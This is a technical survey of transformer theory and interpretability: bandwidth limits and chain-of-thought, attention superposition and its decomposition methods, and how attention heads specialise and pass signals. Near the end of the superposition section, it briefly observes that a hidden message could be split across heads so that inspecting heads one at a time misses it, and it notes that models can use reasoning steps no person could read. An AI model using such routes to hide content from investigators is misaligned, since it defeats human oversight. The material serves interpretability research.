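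The pattern also appeared in more ordinary tasks. Models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a collection than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also struggled to trace a variable through a chain of assignments in Python, which is a form of reachability.

Later models still fail without written reasoning. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the three hard problems at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples of each. The model's accuracy quickly dropped to chance with reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect with reasoning on, even at the lowest setting.

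The most thorough test is *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026), which compared seven theories with the performance of five pretrained language models, again with reasoning off. Two of its three authors had helped create the BAPO model. A task counted as solved if at least one model scored 90% at size 128, after a correction for guessing on most tasks. No model solved majority or reachability.

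They tested 17 kinds of task, and the models failed all six that the BAPO theory classes as hard and nine of the eleven that it classes as easy, including index lookup. (Schnabel and colleagues had printed each item's index next to it, which may have made their version easier.) The theory predicted 8 of the 17 results correctly, while predicting failure every time would have been correct for 15. BAPO-hardness is a fairly reliable sign that a model will fail, but there is little reason to expect success just because a task is BAPO-easy.

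Altabaa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to compute majority. A network with four layers and four heads per layer learned it for every input size up to 256 bits, and some networks trained on at most 32 bits still worked on 256. So the failure of large language models on majority must come from how they represent text or what they learn in training, not from the architecture. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the root cause. For this task at least, "limited bandwidth" describes how the models behave but doesn't explain it.

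### What written intermediate steps make possible

When a model writes a token, it can read that token back at the next step, so a head can find in one place a result that was spread over the whole text. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, with intermediate steps, a BAPO with a bandwidth of only 2 bits and 3 tokens can solve any decidable problem, meaning one that some computer program can always answer correctly in finite time.

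In the proof, the BAPO imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and changes one symbol at a time, and a small internal state. The BAPO writes out the whole tape and the state, then writes them out again after each step of the machine. Each new copy is mostly the same as the last. To write the next symbol, the BAPO needs only the matching symbol in the previous copy, the machine's state and the symbol under the head. This takes very little bandwidth, however long the tape is.

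It can take an enormous number of tokens, though. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore asked how many steps the hard problems really need at constant bandwidth:

| Problem | Steps needed, at least | Steps that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of $n$ bits | order $n$ | order $n \log n$ |
| Triple matching on $n$ numbers | order $n$ | order $n$ |
| Reachability with $n$ points and $m$ arrows | order $m$ | order $n^2$ |
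| Following a chain of $k$ pointers | – | order $k$ |

The lower bounds extend the decoy argument. Tomlinson and colleagues constructed two inputs with opposite answers that look the same to the BAPO at every step if its reasoning is too short to get past the decoys. The BAPO then writes the same reasoning and gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong on one input.

The last row is a longer version of the composition problem. To answer a question like "Who is John's mother's mother's mother?", the model has to write one name per lookup, however many people the prompt mentions. Majority, by contrast, depends on every bit, so the written reasoning has to get longer as the input does.

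The upper bounds required a change to the model. Tomlinson and colleagues noticed that an ordinary BAPO can solve any problem, even one that no computer can solve, by first copying out its input. Wherever the text is then split, one of the two readers has a complete copy of the input and unlimited computing power. They ruled this out by requiring that a BAPO with the same bandwidth could also produce the note. The lower bounds hold with or without this rule.

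GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the theory reasonably well. Its use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off its built-in reasoning and asked for written steps of exactly 50 or 100 words, accuracy on triple matching and reachability only partly recovered, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect answers at size 101. The model did badly on majority because it often refused to count one bit at a time, even though that method is efficient, or jumped straight to a wrong total.

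These bounds apply to BAPOs, but He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved a bound for transformers with any fixed number of layers in *Ceiling of a Task*. If someone replaces a model's written reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens, the model's accuracy can be no higher than the best that a circuit of fixed depth could achieve. If a standard conjecture holds, that limit is chance for the task of multiplying a long sequence of elements from a particular mathematical group. The researchers also trained small transformers on this task. The models solved it at every length tested when they had their written steps, and fell to chance without them.

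Erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, where nobody knows the ceiling. The theorem concerns only whether the model can use the steps, so it also applies to steps that no person could read.

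## When one behaviour is spread across several heads

Designers fix the number and width of a layer's heads before training, and training doesn't reward a model for giving each head exactly one job. Two heads can share a job by attending to the same tokens. If their attention patterns are identical, their OV matrices add, and the pair copies exactly as one head of twice the width would. A behaviour that has to copy 200 directions fits into two heads of width 128, but someone who studied either head alone would see only part of it.

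Attention superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a layer has more units of attention behaviour than heads, where a unit is one rule for where to attend and what to copy. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) predict from this that a single unit may be spread over several heads and that a single head may serve several units.

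Earlier work fits both predictions. He et al. mention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also handle acronyms. They also mention an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs find features that several heads contribute to. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits heads and MLPs into singular directions and reports independent computations within a single component.

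But both predictions can hold without superposition. Two heads with the same pattern spread one behaviour over two heads, and a head with 128 value coordinates has room for several units at right angles. In the stricter sense used for features, superposition means that the units don't all fit at right angles, so the model stores them in overlapping form and they interfere with one another.

### Toy models and a simpler solution

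Anthropic's first toy model, in the May 2023 *Circuits Updates*, used skip-trigrams. These are rules of the form "A … B → C", where C follows B if A appeared earlier. Two examples from the first section, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", conflict because a single head copies the same thing from "keep" in both.

The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain conflicting skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models encoded each one across at least two heads. The researchers called this superposition and warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

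Two months later, in another of its *Circuits Updates* (2023), Anthropic reported that two heads can solve the task exactly for a large number of conflicting rules. The first head attends to the current word and raises the probability of its completion. If the text contains "keep", the second head attends to that word and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current word and writes the opposite of what the first head writes.

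| Text so far | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep it in" | +1 for "mind" | 0 | +1 for "mind" |
| "keep it at" | +1 for "bay" | 0 | +1 for "bay" |
| "put it in" | +1 for "mind" | −1 for "mind" | 0 |
| "look at" | +1 for "bay" | −1 for "bay" | 0 |

So one copying head and one negative copying head are enough. Their outputs cancel because the algorithm requires it, not because the layer lacks capacity. Anthropic wrote that it was no longer sure the example was superposition, at least in the strict sense.

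A partial reply is that models trained on the task don't learn this clean division. Instead, each head handles a subset of the rules. This makes the heads harder to interpret, but it is weak evidence of superposition because an exact solution was available.

A third toy model, in *Circuits Updates*, of January 2024, makes a better case. The researchers invented five attention units, each with a sparse OV matrix and, for every sample, a random sparse attention pattern. A model had to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. It learned a set of weights that mixed the five patterns into two, and it used the same weights to mix the five OV matrices. Write $m_f$ for the two weights that belong to unit $f$. Multiplying out the mixtures gives the output, before a final step that sets negative numbers to zero:

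$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g}\,(m_f \cdot m_g)\; A_f\, W_g\, x$$

Here $A_f$ is the attention pattern of unit $f$ and $W_g$ is the OV matrix of unit $g$. The terms with $f = g$ are the intended ones. The rest are interference, because they use one unit's attention pattern to fetch information through another unit's OV matrix. Some interference is unavoidable, since five arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. If the arrows were evenly spaced, each would have a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

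The trained weights formed a regular arrangement that strongly resembled the arrangements in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Anthropic tended not to see superposition when the OV matrices were dense. The equation suggests this is because a dense $W_g$ disturbs nearly all coordinates of the output, while a sparse one disturbs only a few.

This shows that superposition over heads can work, but the researchers gave the model its attention patterns and let it mix them freely. A real head must compute its pattern from its own queries and keys, and a softmax cannot produce the negative weights these mixtures may contain.

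Another toy problem from 2023 keeps the reading word fixed and makes the answer depend on two source tokens. It is like a text that names two paints and ends with "makes", where the model has to name the mixture. With four possible paints, one trained head learned to attend to red if it was present, otherwise to blue, then green, then yellow. A second head learned the reverse order, so together they always covered both paints. Each head could also rule out some mixtures, since the head that puts red first attends to blue only when there is no red.

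A single head can also solve this problem if it has at least four value coordinates. It attends equally to both paints, each paint raises the score of every mixture that contains it, and the right mixture scores highest. Yet models with two such heads still learned the complicated method. The argument for superposition is stronger for heads with only one value coordinate, because two of those also learned the task with much less capacity.

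*Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from the MATS research programme, tested whether training can put rules that a model has spread over several heads back into one head each. It trained a new layer, with twice as many heads, to imitate the old one. Each new head multiplies its attention weight for every pair of positions by a gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair. In one test, a four-head model had learned five skip-trigrams, four of them in single heads and one across all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, every skip-trigram depended on one head, and removing any of the others did not affect it. The researchers have shown this only in toy models, and the method doesn't address behaviours spread over several layers.

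### Replacing a layer with thousands of one-dimensional heads

He and colleagues took a similar approach to real language models. Their method, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with a much larger number of very simple heads. It works as follows:

1. Each Lorsa head has ordinary queries and keys, which give it an attention pattern $A^h$.
2. Its value is a single number per token, the dot product of the residual stream with one direction $w_v^h$.
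3. It adds up these numbers, weighted by attention, to get one activation for the reading position: $z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j)$.
4. The layer keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest activations at that position and sets the rest to zero.
5. Each remaining head writes its activation along one output direction, $w_o^h$, and the layer adds the results together.

Training makes the output as close as possible to that of the original layer. He and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer for every layer of two models:

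| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of queries and keys | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads kept at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, relative to the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

A one-dimensional head's activation splits exactly into one contribution from each source token, so a researcher can see which tokens contributed to it as well as where the head attended. The two can differ, since a head may attend strongly to a token whose value is zero.

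The queries and keys could not be simplified as much, because Lorsa became much less accurate if they were narrower than the original ones, or if there were fewer separate sets of them than original heads. So groups of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia, and 128 in Llama, share one attention pattern. He et al. acknowledge that such a group looks much like an ordinary head with most of its value coordinates switched off at any one time. But Lorsa did more than copy the original patterns. It left 11.3% of the variance in the output unexplained when it learned its own queries and keys, compared with 12.4% when they were frozen at the original values.

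To test the first prediction, He and colleagues worked out how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributed to each Lorsa head. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of the Lorsa head's output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | about a half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

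The paper's main text says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but these figures, from its appendix, put the share at about half. The 25% figure matches the share of units that need three or more heads. In one example, a Lorsa head predicts "you" after a word such as "thank" if the same pair appeared earlier in the text. Its output came almost equally from two original heads in the same layer, both of which also do this kind of copying for other words.

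Half is a large share, but it depends somewhat on the threshold, which counts a unit as spread even if one head produces 89% of its output. It also depends on treating Lorsa heads as the model's real units, though they leave roughly a ninth of the variance unexplained.

An addition in Llama-3.1-8B shows how several narrow signals can identify something that none of them identifies alone. Given "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in one layer carried information about the first number to the final position, and three in another layer did so for the second:

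| Number | First head responds to | Second head responds to | Third head responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | last digit 4, 5 or 6 | last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 55 to 99 | 38 to 63 | last digit 2 |

Only 36 satisfies all three conditions in the first row. In the second row, the two ranges leave 55 to 63, and 62 is the only number there that ends in 2.

Three yes-or-no signals can distinguish only eight cases, so these heads could not identify all 100 possible numbers by themselves. They belong to a larger family, and much of the information is in which members are active. If a family had 30 members and any three could be active, there would be 4,060 combinations. He et al. don't report how the six heads map onto Llama's original heads, so the example shows how simple units combine but doesn't establish that this particular sum is spread over several heads.

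Even heads this simple can have more than one use. The Lorsa head that responds to a last digit of 2 in an addition also responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when the second number is 2. These could equally be one concept that has no short description or several units that Lorsa failed to separate.

Replacing 12 original heads with 6,000 Lorsa heads does not prove superposition, because He and colleagues chose that number in advance and most of the Lorsa heads turned out to be inactive. The 12 original heads also have 768 value coordinates between them, so up to 768 one-dimensional units could fit without overlapping.

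Other researchers can now use Lorsa without training it themselves. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with similar replacements for the MLPs, so users can trace a computation through all of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, avoid the problem of imitation by taking the model's own weights apart. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

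$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent has rank 1, so it reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter for each token, and training pushes it to mark as few as possible. The rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output much. During training, an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. This rules out a decomposition that works only because two errors cancel.

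They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads of width 128 in each layer. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any position.

The method treats the query matrices of all six heads as one tall matrix, and does the same for keys and values. A subcomponent can therefore belong to one head or to all of them, and most had some weight in every head. By itself this is poor evidence of shared work, as Bushnaq and colleagues say, because a weight need not have any effect. They looked for better evidence in the attention scores. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score in head $h$ between a reading token $i$ and a source token $j$ is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

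$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\;\big(U_{Q,c}^h \cdot R_{i-j}\, U_{K,c'}^h\big)\;(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The first and last factors do not depend on $h$, so a given pair of subcomponents responds to the same two properties of the text in every head. Only the middle factor, which sets the strength at each distance, differs between heads.

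In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent mattered on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). In several heads, they interacted most strongly at short distances. One of those heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and others also attend to it, but less. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had it. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. So a single pair of subcomponents drives previous-token attention across most of the layer, which is good evidence for the first prediction in this model.

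Several heads that look at the same token could be making redundant copies, or each could be copying something different. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the directions the heads read overlap about as much as random subspaces do, or slightly less, while the directions they write to overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. The researchers describe these effects as very weak, and only tentatively suggest that the heads read different information because one head could not read it all.

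The arithmetic supports that interpretation more strongly than the measurement alone might suggest. Each head reads 128 directions out of 768. Random subspaces of that size almost never share a direction, so five heads would together read $5 \times 128 = 640$ independent directions of the previous token even if their subspaces were random. The comparison does rule out large-scale redundancy, which would put the overlap far above the random level, but it doesn't establish how much of what the heads read is useful later. The heads also divide their attention differently, so some of them receive the previous token only weakly, mixed with other tokens.

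The head that attends most to the previous token also illustrates the second prediction. The same query subcomponent interacts with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This interaction directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. Both behaviours share the same softmax, so within one head, more attention to the previous token leaves less for the last full stop. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that such competition may be why some heads attend to punctuation only when it is close.

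Some behaviours are less widely spread. One query subcomponent responds to verbs like "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and the other mainly for "there", and helps the model recognise phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". The interaction happens mostly in one head, with a little in a second and almost none in the other four. It is rather crude, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

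These results come from one layer of a tiny model, and the decomposition is imperfect. The decomposed model predicts text almost as well as the original when it uses every subcomponent, but when it uses only the ones that supposedly matter, it does about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. So either the list is missing something important, or the second network marks too few subcomponents.

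### Anthropic's attempt at a replacement layer

Anthropic also tried to replace a whole attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), describe a layer with many heads that they trained to imitate an original layer, much as in Lorsa. They did not fix each head's OV path at one dimension, however. They used a penalty that favoured simple heads and left training to find the right width:

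$$\big[\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the products of each path's two matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be small for matrices of low rank. The limits on $\beta$ make sense if we work out two cases:

- Take two unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which needs one direction of strength 1 in both paths. In separate heads they cost $1 + 1 = 2$. In a single head both sums are 2, so the cost is $4^\beta$, which is more than 2 if $\beta$ is above ½. The penalty therefore separates them.
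- Now take a single behaviour that matches tokens along $N$ directions and copies $M$ directions from whatever it finds. In one head it costs $(NM)^\beta$. Splitting it into heads with one direction in each path would take $NM$ heads, at a cost of $NM$, which is more if $\beta$ is below 1. The penalty therefore keeps it together.

With this method, the researchers found heads that implemented specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to copy what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. But the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to scale to large numbers of heads and had many settings to choose, and the researchers had no clear measure for comparing versions. They concluded that the approach would probably work but would not be easy, and turned to simpler experiments.

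One of these provides a fairly direct test of the first prediction. A multitoken transcoder learns a large set of features that read from source tokens and write to other positions. Each feature has its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, which determines how it moves information between positions. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which every feature had to use only one head. At the same accuracy, that version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of its features attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers regard this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

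If forcing each feature into a single head requires more features, that is better evidence for spreading than for superposition in the strict sense. The same increase would occur if a behaviour needed two heads because it was too wide for one.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that units extend over several layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same accuracy. They consider this significant evidence. But both layers read from the residual stream, which carries earlier content forward, so a feature present in layer 4 may still be there in layer 10. A joint autoencoder would then need fewer active features even if the two layers used them for unrelated things.

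None of these simpler tools explains why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break attention scores down into pairs of matching query and key features. With one direction per feature, they had to use too many features at once to reproduce the original patterns accurately. When He and colleagues tried to narrow Lorsa's queries and keys, they met the same obstacle. Kamath and colleagues, whose example about Aunt Sally appears in the first section, have since made progress by tracing which features at the two tokens produce the attention between them.

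### Superposition or division of labour

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to use the word "superposition" only when a layer implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. Even that condition is easy to meet if each computation is a single direction. In the layer they studied, they found 226 active value subcomponents and six heads. Those heads are each 128 wide, which gives 768 value coordinates, or more than three per subcomponent, so the layer could copy all 226 without storing any of them in overlapping form.

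Attention patterns are much scarcer than value coordinates, since the same 226 subcomponents have to share six patterns at each reading position. If two subcomponents would ideally read from different tokens but use the same heads, neither can get exactly the pattern it needs. So if trained models have attention superposition in the strict sense, it seems more likely to arise from a shortage of patterns than of value coordinates. The competition between the previous token and the last punctuation mark looks like an example, although Bushnaq and colleagues did not measure whether it causes errors.

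A cleaner test would compare the number of independent units with the number that fit without interference, and look for the errors that interference should produce. This requires knowing what the units are. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that nobody knows the underlying features and computations in natural language models, so a head that looks meaningless may serve several purposes or do part of a shared job. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that used the same mixture of heads, they expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for general copying. They found groups of every size, with no natural boundary between them. If units have no typical size, their number depends partly on how finely a researcher divides them.

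The evidence for division of labour is much stronger than the evidence for strict superposition, which remains unproven outside toy models. Three methods, each applied to a different model, all revealed behaviours spread across several heads. In the 67-million-parameter model, removing one subcomponent changed attention in many heads at once.

Ordinary division of labour also matters most for capacity. Superposition would let a layer fit in more behaviours, with more errors, but it would not add any value coordinates. Sharing a behaviour across heads lets it exceed the width of one head. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads that attend to the same token can together copy up to eight times as many directions from it as one head can. A hidden message too long for one head could therefore still pass through a layer in pieces, and an investigator who examined the heads one at a time might not recognise any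 of the pieces.

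## What single heads specialise in and how they signal to later heads

Researchers have named many attention heads after a job the head does on one kind of text. On other text, these heads often do other things too, and many can do their named job only because an earlier head has marked the right token.

### Four well-known types of head

Descriptions of these four types date from 2021 to 2023:

| Type | Where it attends | What it writes |
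|---|---|---|
| Induction | To whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token | Makes that token more likely to come next |
| Name mover | From the end of a sentence to a name | Makes that name more likely |
| Copy suppression | To an earlier copy of a word the model is about to predict | Makes that word less likely |
| Successor | To an item in an ordered series, such as "16" | Makes the next item, "17", more likely |

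If a text mentions "Anna Brandt" and later "Anna" again, an induction head attends from the second "Anna" to "Brandt" and copies it forward. The token "Brandt" doesn't itself show that it came after "Anna", so a head in an earlier layer has to write that information onto it, as happened to "Sally" in the first section's example from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Name movers come from a task with sentences like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The standard account of how GPT-2 small does this, from 2022, has three steps:

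1. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads bring this information to the last token and write a signal there.
3. The signal changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy what they attend to.

Most of the work below uses this name task, because researchers already knew which heads were involved.

### Most heads have several roles

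Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the results of the 12 heads placed side by side. Every feature $i$ is then a direction $d_i$ with $12 \times 64 = 768$ coordinates, and each block of 64 belongs to one head. The length of a block shows how much of the feature comes from head $k$:

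$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Researchers inspected the ten features with the highest share for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to have at least two roles.

(This is probably the attempt that He and colleagues describe as a failure for most heads. If so, that is too strong, since the survey found several roles for those heads and not none.)

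The 90% figure is rough, because one researcher judged all 144 heads by eye and the autoencoders capture the layers imperfectly. But Kissane and colleagues also checked one case without an autoencoder. Two unrelated kinds of feature were attributed to head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10, counting from zero). One copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and the other continues web addresses with plausible random characters. The researchers built a test set for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 10.2 did the most damage on both sets.

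The survey also helped explain why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5. The researchers measured each one's induction score, the average attention it gives to the token that the repeated pattern suggests. On random repeated tokens, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with one matching token. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token but above 0.7 with longer matches.

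They then took natural examples in which at least two tokens matched and replaced the earlier of the two with a random token. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. So head 5.1 specialises in longer matches, and the two heads are less redundant than one would expect from their shared name. But this is only one pair in one small model, and an earlier study of a two-layer model found the long-match behaviour in both of that model's induction heads.

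### How heads behave on ordinary text

Researchers usually name a head for what it does on a narrow set of prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying heads across a broad range of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of their induction heads did not need an exact match. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This attention came from a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The matching was inexact only in the QK path, and the OV path copied the line break as in ordinary induction.

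Earlier work had identified another head as part of the circuit that tracks the width of the current line. In that role, it attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also attends between the pieces of years and long words that the tokenizer has split, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776" and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, which is good evidence that the behaviours are distinct.

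Even a clear behaviour can have limits that are hard to see. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the examples had suggested that it treated some years differently, and the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way.

The original name for a third head was too narrow. Researchers had called it an answer-selection head because it copies the label of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples from ordinary text that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seemed to match content the model had marked as relevant with places where the model was about to mention such content, including in dialogues and sentiment-classification prompts. The features marking relevant content in these settings were almost at right angles in the residual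 stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad job, but they had looked at only a handful of examples and could not state the job precisely enough to test it.

Cho and colleagues object more generally to sorting heads into a growing dictionary of names. They instead describe each head by the singular vectors of its weight matrices, which places heads in a continuous space where similar heads lie close together. Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found that the roles of individual heads depend on their interactions with other heads, which is a further problem for naming them.

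### Marks that one head leaves for another

The fourth head in *HeadVis* attends between places that don't belong together. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The query for a country had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relationship.

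On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about a laugh. The passage described a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned a Zambian charity. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to the charity's name and written features for Zambia onto "a". The later head's keys read those features, so the head attended to "a" as it would to a Zambian token. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

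(With the names of the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but also far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention.)

A reader could not have told from the passage that "a" carried a mark for Zambia. A later head can read such a mark through its keys, queries or values. Reading it through the keys, as here, changes how much attention the marked token receives. Reading it through the queries changes where that token attends, and reading it through the values passes the mark on to other tokens.

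### Finding a signal in the weights

If two heads communicate, the directions that the earlier one writes should overlap with those that the later one reads. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2021. If $W_1$ is the OV matrix of the earlier head and $W_2$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, the score is

$$\text{score}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

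where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score worked in toy models. But Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that in GPT-2 small, heads that were known to communicate did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They solved this by using a singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 pieces of rank 1. Each piece $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ reads the direction $v_k$ and writes the direction $u_k$. The score of a single piece reduces to $\lVert W_2 u_k \rVert / \lVert W_2 \rVert_F$, which is how strongly the later head reads that one direction. The score of the whole head is an average over its pieces:

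$$\text{score}(W_1, W_2)^2 = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \cdot \frac{\lVert W_2 u_k \rVert^2}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2}$$

This explains why the original score was so noisy. Suppose all 64 pieces are equally large and the later head reads one of them five times as strongly as each of the others. The score for the whole head would then be only 17% higher than if the later head read that piece as strongly as the others.

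One of the 64 pieces of inhibition head 8.6 matched name mover 9.9 far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each, and a head that detects duplicate names communicated with the inhibition heads through two pieces. The method failed for the link between previous-token heads and induction heads, which runs through the keys, so Merullo and colleagues have not shown that all signals between heads are this small.

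The researchers then deleted these pieces from the weights. They measured how much more the name mover attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Deleting one piece of one inhibition head typically reduced this difference by 7–14%, even though several other heads were still sending a similar signal. (One of the four inhibition heads, 7.3, had little effect.)

To find out what the signal means, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of an inhibition head with a point on the line its main piece writes to. Moving the point one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second. The replacement contained nothing from the prompt, so the signal must be about the names' positions, not the names themselves.

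Experiments like this can mislead, because pushing activations along a direction may switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the natural signals between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and reversed its choice in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers optimised for this purpose did only slightly better, with 111.5% and 45.1%.

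Kissane and colleagues worked out what "position" means here. Their features responded to a repeated name that had previously come before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced the outputs of the two layers that contain the induction heads with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text, but the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. So the signal seems to depend largely on whether the repeated name followed "and".

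### Overloading the signal with a longer list

A signal that can separate two names might not be able to separate ten. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a task in which the prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. For example, if the prompt lists a cup, a fork and a vase, then the fork and the cup, the answer is "vase". They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

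Moving along one direction could make the name mover attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore combined the main directions of three inhibition heads and tried a grid of points in that three-dimensional space. Each object in the list had a wedge-shaped region where the name mover attended to it. The wedges became thinner as the list grew, and started to break up at around nine or ten objects.

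They then edited the signal, setting it to a point in the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieved with four. The improvement is good evidence that this small space controls which object the model retrieves, and that the unedited model often fails to set the signal correctly. It doesn't show that the model got better at working out which object was missing, because the edit gave it the position of the right answer.

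The crowding also fits the earlier bit estimates. Choosing one of ten objects takes 3.3 bits, and by Shannon's formula, three coordinates can carry that much only if the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 3.6. A signal that uses only a few coordinates can therefore reach its capacity after a handful of options.

### Tracing why a head attends to a token

*Talking Heads* started from heads that were already known to communicate, and looked for signals in the weights alone. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, started from a particular prompt instead. They split a head's attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ into one term for each singular direction:

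$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

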